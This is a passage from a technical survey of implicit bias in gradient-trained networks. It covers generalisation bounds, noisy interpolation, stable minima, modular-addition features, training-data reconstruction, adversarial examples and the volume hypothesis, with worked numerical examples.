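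This bound can distinguish real labels from random ones. If the n inputs are mutually perpendicular and have length 1, a classifier can fit any labels, but its margin is at most 1/√n, so B/(γ√n) is at least 1 for every n. With 10,000 examples, that limit on the margin is 0.01, so labels that allow a margin of 0.1 must have a pattern that random labels on such inputs can't have.

Gradient descent on separable data converges to the direction with the largest margin, which gives the smallest bound among classifiers that fit the data. But the bound holds however the weights were found, so after training we can measure the margin and evaluate the bound without knowing which problem training solved. Choosing γ after seeing the data adds only a small term. The equivalence matters when we want a guarantee before training. Suppose some classifier w* of length 1 puts every example the source can produce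 on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of at least γ*. Then the maximum-margin classifier has a margin of at least γ* on any training set, so its test error is at most 2B/(γ*√n) plus the last term.

The same step works for other regularisers. If the true function f* fits the training data exactly, then the fit f̂ with the smallest R satisfies

R(f̂) ≤ R(f*).

So f̂ belongs to the set of functions f with R(f) ≤ R(f*), and any bound for that set applies to f̂. The result is useful only if R(f*) is small and the set has low complexity. The data also have to be free of noise, or f* won't fit them.

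### Products of norms in deep networks

For a network with L layers and weight matrices A₁, …, A_L, one of the simplest bounds that Ledent and colleagues review has a leading term of

B√L · ‖A₁‖ ‖A₂‖ ⋯ ‖A_L‖ / (γ√n),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and γ is now the smallest training score. The norms multiply because each layer can stretch what the previous one passes on. The bound has to allow for an input that every layer stretches as much as possible, even if no real input behaves like this.

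Suppose each matrix has ten singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. No layer makes any vector longer, but each ‖A‖ is √10. With inputs of length 1 and γ = 1, the term falls below 1 only when n exceeds L × 10^L. This requires more than 3,000 examples for three layers, 500,000 for five and 10¹¹ for ten.

For a homogeneous network, a larger margin relative to the size of the weights tightens this bound. But the theorem about KKT points doesn't guarantee that the margin will be large enough to make the bound useful.

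Other bounds multiply the largest singular values instead, which gives a product of 1 in this example. They also contain factors that grow with width or depth, and Ledent and colleagues describe them as mostly vacuous, by large margins. Replacing part of the product with the size of the neurons' activity on the training inputs tightens these bounds, because that activity is usually much smaller than the worst case.

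### Low rank and composition

Since deep networks trained with weight decay tend towards low rank, Ledent and colleagues looked for a bound that improves when the rank is low. They split each layer's weight matrix into a part with large singular values and a part with small ones. They count free parameters for the first part because it has low rank, and use a norm-based bound for the second because its norm is small. The best place to split depends on the trained weights, and the theorem still holds if we choose it after training.

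For linear networks, the resulting bound contains the sum of squared weights, which defines the representation cost. In a very deep linear network whose matrices have a largest singular value of about 1, the number of examples needed is roughly the sum of squared weights per layer multiplied by the total number of inputs and outputs. As depth grows, the sum per layer approaches the rank of the matrix that the whole network computes. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 classes and rank 10, this gives about 20,000 examples, compared with a million from counting all the entries of that matrix.

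Nonlinear networks of width W, depth L and rank r need about W r L² examples, compared with W²L² from counting parameters. For a five-layer network of width 1,000 and rank 10, that is about 250,000 examples instead of 25 million. Even the smaller number exceeds MNIST's 60,000 training images, and both estimates leave out constants and logarithms.

In the experiments of Ledent and colleagues, the new bounds grew more slowly with width than earlier ones. This is an improvement, because on MNIST the true gap between training and test error stayed about constant as width increased. But the comparison left out the bounds' constants and logarithmic factors, so it can't show that any of them is below 1. Ledent and colleagues say that their bounds are vacuous for large networks without aggressive optimisation.

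The MNIST networks were also designed to encourage low rank. They had four linear layers before each nonlinear hidden layer and were trained with the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. The bound is valid for any weights, but nobody has shown that ordinary gradient training makes the weights of nonlinear networks low-rank enough for the bound to be useful. Most of the theory concerns the rank of the neurons' activity, which is closely related but not identical to the rank of the weights.

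Huang and colleagues' theorem instead assumes that the target function is composed of pieces with few inputs. It allows any sufficiently large width, so it covers overparameterised networks, and the error it guarantees depends on K, the limit on the product of the layers' norms. For example, a function of 1,024 inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on for ten levels, with each piece having a bounded slope. The theorem guarantees that some network approximates this function with an error of order K^(−1/60). Without the tree structure, the guaranteed error is of order K^(−1/11,777).

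The structure makes a large difference, but halving the bound in the first guarantee still means multiplying K by 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. Huang and colleagues also bound the error of learning from examples, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs to each piece rather than the total number of inputs. They cite the implicit bias of gradient methods as a reason to study networks with small norms, but their theorems assume the limit on the norm and don't show that training achieves it.

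### When the least-norm network fits noise

If the training answers contain noise, the true function doesn't fit them, and the inequality R(f̂) ≤ R(f*) no longer holds. An exact equivalence may then let us prove that the solution predicts badly. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved this for the network that fits the data with the smallest weights and biases, which is also the fit that minimises ∫√(1 + x²)|f″(x)|dx. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each answer is f*(x) plus independent noise.

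Joining neighbouring points with straight lines would keep every prediction between two observed answers, so the error would stay proportional to the noise. The least-norm network overshoots because it uses fewer kinks. For the points (0, −1), (0.1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (1, −1), it extends the line through the first two points and the line through the last two until they meet at x = 0.5, where it predicts 4, although no training answer is above 0. Moving the outer points to x = 0.09 and x = 0.91 raises the prediction to 40.

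The height of such a spike is proportional to 1/t, where t is the larger of the two outer gaps divided by the middle gap. For t to be small, both outer gaps have to be small, so with random inputs the probability that t is below some small number s is proportional to s². If we measure error by its pth power, the average contribution of the spikes behaves like

∫ t^(−p) · t dt

near t = 0. This is finite for p below 2 and infinite from p = 2 upwards.

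The theorems of Joshi and colleagues have the same threshold, p = 2. For 1 ≤ p < 2, which includes absolute error (p = 1), the network's error is at most C/(2 − p) times the error of the true function, where C is a constant, with probability approaching one as n grows. For squared error (p = 2), the network's error grows without bound as n increases, even if the true function is zero everywhere and the noise is Gaussian. The estimate above suggests that this growth is only about as fast as log n.

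The average absolute error over all possible training sets is infinite, because in rare cases the two inputs nearest one end of the input range almost coincide and the network extends a nearly vertical line to that end.

All these problems disappear when the inputs are evenly spaced instead of random. Spikes are then at most twice as high as the curve would be without them, and the error stays within a constant factor of the noise for every p. The regulariser and the noise are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from where the inputs fall. The error also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues cite concurrent work in which similar networks have bounded error in classification, where a spike's height doesn't matter because only the sign counts.

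Training that balances the fit against the norm, instead of fitting every answer exactly, would converge to the true function under mild assumptions. It isn't clear how closely gradient descent without weight decay follows the least-norm solution in this regression problem, although earlier experiments found similar spikes in networks trained this way.

### Large steps in one dimension

Gradient descent with a fixed step size η can settle only where the curvature of the loss is at most 2/η, and this can prevent it from fitting noise. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered n evenly spaced inputs whose answers are pure noise. With high probability, the loss has curvature of at least order n² at every shallow ReLU network that fits all n answers, so training can settle on such a network only if η is of order 1/n² or smaller.

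With larger steps, training can only settle on functions that leave some of the noise unfitted. Qiao and colleagues show that the weighted integral of |f″| is still bounded, but the bound has an extra term that depends on the remaining training loss. They use this to bound the error of every function training can settle on, however many neurons the network has.

The gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), apart from logarithmic factors, in the interior of the data. For uniformly distributed inputs, the interior can be the middle two thirds of the range. The squared distance from the true function shrinks like n^(−4/5), so a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 40. No method can do substantially better for all functions with a limited total change of slope. Methods whose predictions are linear in the training answers, such as smoothing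 splines and networks in the kernel regime, can't do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case, so the same increase in data reduces the squared distance by a factor of only about 22.

The second result assumes that the true function bends no more than the step size allows, and that the trained network fits the noisy data at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent finds such a network, but in their experiments it did for a wide range of step sizes. Test error was lowest at intermediate step sizes, because small steps let the network fit noise and very large ones ruled out functions as curved as the true one.

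### Large steps in many dimensions

The guarantee becomes much weaker when there are many inputs. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study training points distributed uniformly in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The step size again limits a weighted sum of the network's bends. Up to constant factors, a kink at distance t from the centre has weight

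(1 − t)^(d + 2).

For a kink halfway to the edge, the weight is 1/8 when d = 1 but 1/4,096 when d = 10. A neuron can therefore have large weights and hardly affect the curvature if it is active only on a small cap near the surface. In high dimensions, most of the ball's volume lies near the surface, and the number of non-overlapping caps grows exponentially with d. Many neurons can then each fit a few noisy points, which Liang and colleagues call neural shattering.

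They prove that the gap between training and test error still goes to zero as n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d + 2)) up to logarithms, but in the worst case it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d + 1)). Halving this lower limit takes 45 times as much data when d = 10 and more than 10¹⁵ times as much when d = 100. For networks that minimise the loss with weight decay, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it. Limits on the size of the weights and on the curvature both lead to an integral of |f″| in one dimension, but they give very different guarantees in many dimensions.

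The lower limit applies to the worst function that training could settle on, but gradient descent might reach a better one. Liang and colleagues tested whether it does by training networks on noisy samples of a linear function.

| | Large steps, no weight decay | Small steps with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 1/n at which the error fell, d = 5 | about 0.1 | above 0.5 |
| Mean squared error, d = 10, 512 examples | 1.105 | 0.055 |
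| Neurons in the d = 10 network | each active on at most 10% of the data | all remained active |

The noise had a variance of 1, so we would expect an error of 1.105 from a network that had fitted the noise almost completely. At a power of 0.1, sixteen times as much data reduces the error by only a quarter. The two columns differ in both step size and weight decay, so they don't show how much each contributed. The theory covers only two-layer networks and inputs spread uniformly in a ball. Images and text are distributed very differently, and Liang and colleagues leave such data to later work.

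### Bounds that cover a whole set

All the bounds so far hold simultaneously for every function in some set, a property called uniform convergence. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that this approach can fail even if the set contains only the functions that training is likely to produce. As Zhang summarises their result, the best two-sided bounds of this kind are almost vacuous for certain constructed data sources, even after accounting as fully as possible for the implicit bias of gradient descent.

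A linear example shows how this can happen. Each input has one informative coordinate, equal to 0.05 times its label, and a million noise coordinates that form a random vector of length 1. In so many dimensions, different noise vectors are almost perpendicular. After training on 100 examples, the maximum-margin classifier points almost exactly along w = Σyᵢxᵢ. On a new example, the informative coordinate adds 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 to the score y(w·x), while the noise adds or subtracts only about 0.01, so the test error is practically zero.

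Reversing the noise vector in every training example gives a dataset exactly as likely as the original. But the classifier trained on the original data misclassifies every example in the new dataset, with a score of about 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 on each. A two-sided uniform bound must allow for the difference between true error and error on any likely dataset, for every classifier that training is likely to produce. Here that difference is almost 1, so the bound is almost vacuous even though we know exactly which classifier training selects. The margin bound is vacuous too, because the margin is about 0.11, which makes 2B/(γ√n) about 1.8.

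One reply is that the classifier in the example does much worse on the reversed dataset than on new data, whereas a guarantee only has to rule out doing much better on the training set than on new data. Zhang makes a similar reply to Nagarajan and Kolter's extension to PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to networks drawn at random from a distribution. Zhang argues that the extension is a problem mainly when training error is much larger than test error, which is of less practical interest.

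Jeffrey Negrea and colleagues gave the other reply, also in 2019. They compare the trained network with a substitute from a simpler set, use uniform convergence only for the substitute, and bound the difference in error separately. In the linear example, the substitute could be the classifier that ignores the noise coordinates. Its error is easy to bound, and it agrees with the trained classifier on almost every new example. But we have to know which coordinates are noise to choose this substitute.

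A more general objection is that no bound computed from the training data and the trained network can be close to the true error for every source. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, attribute a result of this kind for overparameterised models to Michael Gastpar and colleagues. For example, in the regression on the single point x = (1, 2), training ends at the same weights whether or not they match the true rule, so any number computed from the example and the trained weights is the same in both cases. A bound can be valid in both cases, but it can't be tight in both unless it uses more information about the source.

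### Measures that change when the error does not

Even a vacuous bound might be useful if it rose and fell with the test error. Zhang and Louis tested this by changing one training setting at a time and comparing the test error with quantities computed from the trained weights. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing and measured its path norm, which combines the products of weights along every path from input to output.

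| Optimiser and step size | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum and random batches, 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | around 10⁻¹, changing direction as data increase |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts between 10⁵ and 10⁶, then falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error barely differed between the three set-ups. Dividing the path norm by the margin, as margin bounds do, didn't remove the differences.

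Part of the explanation is that normalisation layers make the scale of many weights irrelevant to the output. Zhang and Louis prove that in a scale-invariant network, two different schedules for the step size and weight decay can produce the same function at every step while the weights grow far larger under one of them. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights then differs between the two runs, even though their predictions are identical.

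Another explanation is that, in linear regression, the norm we measure may not be the one that training minimises. The p-norm of the weights w is (Σ|wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), so p = 2 gives the Euclidean norm. In earlier work, Zhang and Louis found that if training minimises the p-norm, with p above 1 and at most 2, the r-norm of the solution changes steadily with the number of examples when r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off when r is above it. For example, the sum of absolute values (r = 1) keeps changing for p = 2 but levels off for p = 1.2. This is a good reason to find out which regulariser training minimises before using a norm to compare networks.

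One objection is that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because implicit bias affects which function training selects. Zhang and Louis accept this when the function changes in a way that matters, but they object to measures that vary by orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same.

Less sensitive measures can fail in other ways. One well-regarded PAC-Bayesian measure changed little with the optimiser, but it was also nearly identical for MNIST, the clothing images and CIFAR-10, whose test errors were clearly different. Zhang and Louis also examined a bound based on compressing the trained network, which is below the trivial value. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and close to its test error. The complexity term hardly changed with the number of examples. Such a bound is valid but does not explain why the original network,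 which has almost no training error, predicts well.

The bound that best followed the difficulty of the data depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, which Zhang and Louis estimate with a model of infinitely wide networks. It ranked the three datasets correctly and fell at about the right rate as the amount of data grew. But it doesn't use the trained weights and is the same for every optimiser, so it can't measure what gradient training contributes.

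### The data have to suit the regulariser

A regulariser gives a useful guarantee when the true rule scores low on it, and the same rule can score low on one regulariser and high on another. Suppose there are n = 10,000 training examples, and each input consists of d = 10,000 numbers that are 1 or −1. Gradient descent and coordinate descent maximise the margin in different norms, and there are standard error bounds for both margins. For coordinate descent, whose norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, the leading term of the bound is √(2 log(2d))/(γ√n), where γ is the margin.

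The table gives the leading terms without further constants, using the margin that a simple classifier based on the true pattern achieves.

| Pattern in the data | Gradient descent | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|
| The first number equals the label, and the rest are random | 1 | 0.04 |
| In each example, a random 60% of the numbers equal the label | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The guarantee is better for coordinate descent when one number in the input determines the label, and for gradient descent when the evidence is spread over all the numbers. The theorems about which margin each method maximises are true in both rows, so we need information about the source of the data to know which row applies.

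The training set can provide some of this information. If the labels don't suit the regulariser, the measured margin will be small, as it is for random labels on perpendicular inputs. But a small margin doesn't prove that the network will predict badly. In the example with a million noise coordinates, the classifier made almost no mistakes on new data even though the margin bound was vacuous.

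## What can the equivalent problem tell us about a particular trained network?

Interpreting a trained network can mean knowing what kind of function training tends to produce, which lets us predict the network's answers from the training data. It can also mean knowing how the network computes those answers, that is, what its neurons respond to and how their outputs combine. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this computation by analysing the parts of individual networks. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) points out that such work usually doesn't explain why training produced the mechanism they find. An equivalent problem describes what kind of function training tends to produce, and for a few simple tasks this description is specific enough to determine the mechanism as well.

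### Predictions between and beyond the data

A wide shallow network with a random first layer learns approximately a cubic spline if its kinks are evenly spread. We can therefore write down its predictions without looking at its weights. For training inputs 0, 1 and 2 with answers y₀, y₁ and y₂, the spline's value at x = 0.5 is

0.406y₀ + 0.688y₁ − 0.094y₂.

Raising the third answer by 1 lowers the prediction at x = 0.5 by 0.094, even though the third point lies beyond the second. When training adjusts both layers with weight decay and the answers are 0, 1 and 0, the solution is tent-shaped. A small change to the third answer then has no effect at x = 0.5, because the left side of the tent depends only on the first two points.

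The equivalent problem also shows what to expect beyond the data. The table compares the spline and the tent with sin(πx/2), which passes through the same three points.

| Input | Cubic spline | Tent | sin(πx/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −4.5 | −3 | 1 |

The exact slope outside the data depends on where the first layer's kinks lie, but past the last kink every such network continues in a straight line, so if we suspect the true function is a wave, we know in advance not to trust the network there.

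The additive-model result of Heiss and colleagues is harder to use in this way when the network has several inputs. Statisticians like ordinary additive models because they can plot each part separately, for example the effect of a house's age on its price. The model in Heiss and colleagues' result has infinitely many parts, one for every direction in the input space. They note that it can approximate any reasonable function on a bounded region, whereas a model with a fixed, finite set of directions can't represent most functions. But with so many parts, and many sets of parts that add up to the same function, no single plot shows the effect of one input.

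When the first layer is random, the learned function determines the weights, because minimising the norm divides each bend in the function among the nearby neurons in a fixed way. This describes the mechanism completely but is not very informative, since none of the thousands of neurons has a distinct role.

### Modular addition

Adding two numbers modulo a prime p means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 71, the answer to 50 + 30 is 9. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned this task and found that it turned each number into an angle, so that adding numbers became adding rotations, as on a clock face. The score of a candidate answer c depended on

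cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where a and b are the two inputs and k is a whole number called the frequency. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. For p = 71 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.996. Adding up all 35 distinct frequencies gives the right answer a score of 35 and every wrong answer a score of −0.5.

Morwani and colleagues derived these features from a margin problem. Their network has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron adds

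(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are lists of p weights. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong one, on the input where this gap is smallest, with the weights scaled to have norm 1. To compute the norm, take the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights, add up the cubes of these lengths and take the cube root.

The theorem applies when the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the training set contains all p² pairs of numbers. Under these conditions, in every network with the largest possible margin, the weights u, v and w of each active neuron are cosine waves that share a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

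The proof replaces the smallest gap with an average over all inputs and wrong answers. This average is a sum of contributions from the neurons. Each neuron's contribution is a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. The norm limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron splits this total equally between two frequencies, every strength shrinks by a factor of √2, so each product falls to 0.35 of its original size and the two products add up to only 0.71 of it. Using a single frequency is therefore best. Morwani and colleagues then combine such neurons into a network with the same gap for every input and wrong answer. Its smallest gap equals the best possible average, so no network can have a larger margin.

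Networks can also add correctly without these waves. One construction in the paper works like a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair of numbers. Even if we balance its weights as well as possible, its margin for p = 71 is only about a sixth of the maximum.

To test the theorem, Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons by gradient descent for p = 71, with a small explicit penalty on the norm. The margin approached the predicted maximum. Each neuron's input weights had almost all their strength at one frequency, and every frequency appeared in the network. A ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, which the theorem doesn't cover, came close to the same pattern, with about 90% of the squared strength at one frequency in a typical neuron. The experiment doesn't show that training would avoid the lookup table, because the table needs 10,082 neurons and the network had only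 500.

This theorem is the most detailed link so far between a margin problem and a network's mechanism, and Morwani and colleagues prove similar theorems for two other algebraic tasks. But Nanda and colleagues had already found the mechanism by inspection, so the theorem explained a known result. It describes the global optimum under an explicit penalty on an unusual norm, and gradient descent doesn't always reach that optimum. The training set also contains every pair, so the theorem can't explain how a network generalises to pairs it hasn't seen.

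The margin problem doesn't describe how the features develop during training either. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies this for a similar network and finds that training repeatedly slows almost to a halt before the network learns a new Fourier feature. According to the paper, explaining precisely in theory how these features emerge is still an open problem.

### Recovering training examples

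By the KKT theorem, the final weights of a homogeneous classifier are a combination of the gradients of its smallest training scores. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) used this relation to recover training images from only the weights of a trained network. They searched for inputs whose gradients would combine to give those weights, and dozens of the inputs they found were recognisable, slightly noisy copies of training images.

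Their main networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons. Each learned from 500 images to tell either animals from vehicles or odd digits from even ones. The networks classified every training image correctly. On new images, their accuracy was 77.6% for animals and vehicles and 88.0% for digits, so a network can generalise reasonably well while its weights contain copies of individual training examples.

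This may be possible because the equations outnumber the unknowns. The digit network has about 1.8 million weights, each giving one equation, while 500 digit images contain only 392,000 pixel values. But the equations are nonlinear, and Haim and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a unique solution.

Different training sets can give a linear classifier the same weights. If the only training example is (1, 2) with label +1, the solution to the margin problem is w = (0.2, 0.4). Training on (5, 0) and (0, 2.5), both with label +1, gives exactly the same weights, so nobody could tell from the weights which dataset was used. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) uses the term "KKT set" for any set of inputs that satisfies the KKT conditions for a given network. The true training set is one such set, but there may be others.

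The reconstructions are also a test of the KKT theorem, which describes only the limit of infinite training. As the theorem predicts, the well-reconstructed images were among those with the smallest scores. This suggests that the weights came close to satisfying the KKT conditions after finite training. The run was long, however, with a million passes through the data and a final training loss below 10⁻⁶, and the first-layer weights started out unusually small. Haim and colleagues found that small starting weights and longer training both improved the reconstructions. The method also worked on a non-homogeneous network with biases in every hidden layer. It became less successful as the training set grew.

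*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the approach to more than two classes and to other losses. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), all such reconstructions have been limited to at most a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks. *ImpMIA* uses the same conditions for the easier task of identifying which candidate examples a network was trained on. Both tasks matter for privacy when the training data are sensitive, such as medical records.

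### Sensitivity to small changes

Trained networks often have adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly to change the prediction. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) showed that the margin problem makes them unavoidable for one kind of data. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The inputs have d coordinates and form k clusters, where k is small compared with d. All inputs in a cluster have the same label, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular.

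If the training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, then with high probability every network that is a KKT point of the margin problem classifies new inputs almost perfectly. But subtracting a single vector z from the positive inputs and adding it to the negative ones changes the network's predicted label for nearly every input. If both labels have a fixed share of the clusters, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/k), while the distance between clusters is of order √d.

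A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose d = 10,000 and there are 25 perpendicular clusters, so the centres have length 100 and are about 141 apart. Let w be the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. At the centre of a positive cluster, the score w·x is 1. A step of length 4 against each of the 25 terms lowers the score by 0.04, so together the steps bring it to zero. Because the steps are perpendicular, their combined length is only 20.

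Frei and colleagues construct a more robust network, with a separate neuron for each cluster that is active only near that cluster. Small steps in the other 24 directions have no effect, and an input at the centre of a cluster has to move a distance of at least 50 before its label changes. The networks that satisfy the KKT conditions aren't linear, but the proof shows that they are sensitive to all the cluster directions at once, like the linear classifier.

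The prediction applies to every KKT point, so we don't need to know which one training reaches. It also doesn't depend on the network's width or starting weights, as long as gradient flow brings the average training loss below 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The same z works for all these networks, which agrees with the observation that adversarial changes made for one network often work on others.

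However, the theorem applies only to shallow networks trained on cleanly labelled clusters that a linear classifier can separate. It doesn't specify the constant in the length of z, so we can't calculate how large a change a particular network would tolerate. Frei and colleagues don't show that the same mechanism causes adversarial examples in image classifiers.

### Estimating a regulariser from trained weights

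For most practical networks, nobody has derived an equivalent problem. Gradient matching, the method that *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* uses to find a regulariser within a chosen family, can supply an estimate instead. If the final weights ŵ minimise L + R_λ, where L is the training loss and R_λ is a member of the family, the two gradients must cancel:

−∇L(ŵ) = ∇R_λ(ŵ).

We can compute everything in this equation except λ. Each weight supplies one equation, and least squares finds the λ that comes closest to satisfying them all.

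Suppose a model trained on the single example x = (1, 2) with y = 5 has weights (0.980, 1.961). The model predicts 4.902, so its error is −0.098 and the loss gradient is (−0.098, −0.196). A ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² has the gradient λ(0.980, 1.961). The two gradients cancel when λ = 0.1.

In a network the match is usually imperfect, and the method scores it by

1 − ‖∇L + ∇R_λ‖² / ‖∇L‖².

A score of 1 means that the gradients cancel exactly, and 0 means that the estimated penalty is no better than none. The score is undefined when the loss gradient is zero, which seriously limits its use for studying interpolating solutions. For example, when linear regression fits the data exactly, the final weights do not reveal the bias towards the least norm.

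The experimenters first tested whether the method could recover penalties that they had put into the loss themselves. They trained ReLU networks with a mixture of two penalties, one on the absolute values of the weights and one on their squares, using 36 combinations of strengths and ten datasets for each. Recovery was accurate for intermediate strengths. Very weak penalties had too little effect to detect. Very strong ones pushed most weights close to zero, where the smoothed version of the absolute value that the method needs looks just like a square.

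Early stopping in linear regression was a harder test, because the penalty is implicit. Ten runs were enough to recover the exact penalty matrix, but they all used the same inputs and stopping time, with new true coefficients and noise each time. Experimenters with real data can seldom produce such runs. Resampling a single dataset worked much less well, and when the noise was low, the estimated matrix was further from the truth than a matrix of zeros. The estimate from fitting just one ridge strength fell towards zero as training continued, as the theory predicts.

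The method can also use the path of training instead of its endpoint, by comparing each step of gradient descent with an accurate calculation of gradient flow over the same time. The experimenters used this version to look for the penalty on steep slopes that Barrett and Dherin derived. This test mainly checks that the estimator works, since the penalty follows from calculus for small enough steps.

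### Replacing dropout with a penalty

Dropout is a more realistic case because its exact effect in deep networks is unknown. The earlier finding that a ridge penalty captures only a small part of this effect comes from 480 networks trained with different depths, widths and dropout rates. In narrow networks, the estimated ridge strength rose at high dropout rates, as one might expect, even though the fit scores were low.

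The retraining test used ten networks that had been trained with a dropout rate of 0.3. Each was trained again from the same starting weights without dropout, once with the estimated penalty and once with no penalty.

| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| With dropout | 98.345% |
| Without dropout | 97.86% |
| Without dropout, with the estimated ridge penalty | 97.85% |

The penalty, which was extremely weak at a strength of about 10⁻⁹, made almost no difference. The typical replacement disagreed with its dropout original on about 1.7% of the test images. Retraining exposed this failure, which could not be seen from the training accuracy because all the networks classified every training example correctly.

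### Why a good fit is not proof

Noisy gradients or unfinished training can lower the score even when the family of penalties is right. A wrong family can also score highly. In the one-point example, the true penalty was ridge with λ = 0.1. Suppose we had considered only penalties on the absolute values, μ(|w₁| + |w₂|), whose gradient at the trained weights (0.980, 1.961) is (μ, μ). The best fit is μ = 0.147, and its score is 0.90, even though the family doesn't contain the true penalty. Retraining with the estimated penalty gives very different weights, (0, 2.46).

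If the training example had been (1, 1), the two weights would have been equal and the gradients of the ridge and absolute-value penalties would have pointed in the same direction, so both penalties would have scored 1. Even if the family includes both, the equations determine only their combined effect. When the gradients are merely similar, the best combination is unique, but a little noise can change it drastically.

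Successful retraining is stronger evidence in a network than in a linear model, because a network's loss has many minima and retraining can fail even after a good match. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* proves that if the gradients cancel and the loss plus the penalty is strongly convex, retraining always returns the original weights, even if the penalty is not the true one. This is why a simplified penalty with ten numbers reproduced the early-stopped weights exactly. In such cases, passing the retraining test adds no evidence beyond a perfect score. The test also requires a part of training that the experimenter can switch off, such as dropout.

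Even a penalty that passes both tests may apply only to the dataset that produced it. Ridge with λ = 0.1 gives the weights (0.980, 1.961), but so does gradient flow without a penalty, started at zero and stopped at time 0.79. If we train on x = (1, 0) instead and stop at the same time, the equivalent ridge strength is 0.84 rather than 0.1, because it depends on the size of the inputs as well as the stopping time. A second dataset is therefore enough to tell the two explanations apart, but for a large language model this would mean another training run. People who have only the published weights usually lack the training data and other details needed even for the first estimate.

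## Is the bias of gradient training what makes deep networks generalise?

Even if we know exactly which problem training solves, and the network it produces predicts well, the bias of gradient training may explain little of that success. If almost every weight setting that fits the data predicts well, a method with no preference among them would do about as well as gradient descent. To find out how much this bias matters, we need to know how the test error would change if we removed it and kept the architecture and the data.

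Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried to remove the bias of gradient training with a procedure called guess-and-check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, checks whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly, and draws again if it doesn't. No step moves the weights towards a better fit, so any bias towards particular solutions comes from the architecture and the random draw.

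The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. It learned to tell apart two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images from between 2 and 32 examples. Although a network of this size can fit the training examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, the guessed networks did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks that SGD had trained to a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy far more of the weight space than those that don't.

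The training sets were tiny because guessing takes a lot of compute. A function that labels images at random gets 32 two-class labels right about once in four billion attempts. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free methods that search near the best weights found so far. These methods also reached an accuracy similar to SGD's, but they don't test the volume hypothesis directly because they don't sample evenly from the weights that fit the training data.

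Chiang and colleagues compared networks only within narrow ranges of training loss, after rescaling the weights so that their size alone couldn't lower the loss. They acknowledge that SGD would otherwise look much better, because most guessed networks have higher losses. But gradient training helps networks reach a low rescaled loss, which means a large margin, so comparing only networks with similar losses removes part of the effect that the experiment is meant to measure.

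### Why random weights favour some functions

A very small network shows how a uniform draw of weights can produce a strong preference among functions. Let

f(x) = w₁ max(0, v₁x) + w₂ max(0, v₂x),

where each of the four weights is −1, 0 or 1. There are 81 settings. Ten of them compute max(0, x), because either neuron can do this alone while the other contributes nothing in any of five ways. Only two settings compute |x|, which needs both neurons.

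If the only training point is x = 1 with answer 1, fourteen settings fit it: ten compute max(0, x), two compute |x| and two compute the straight line f(x) = x. A random fit therefore predicts 0 at x = −1 with probability 10/14, or 71%. Random fitting favours functions that need few neurons, which aren't necessarily the ones a person would call simple. The straight line needs two neurons and is as rare as |x|.

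Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied this effect in larger networks in 2019. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises their results: the probability that random weights compute a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description. In 2021, Chris Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Louis and a colleague argued that SGD behaves much like random sampling among networks that fit the training data, so most of the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture. Their approximation requires infinitely wide networks. Later work by Mingard and colleagues found that pushing random networks into a "chaotic" regime weakens this preference and harms generalisation.

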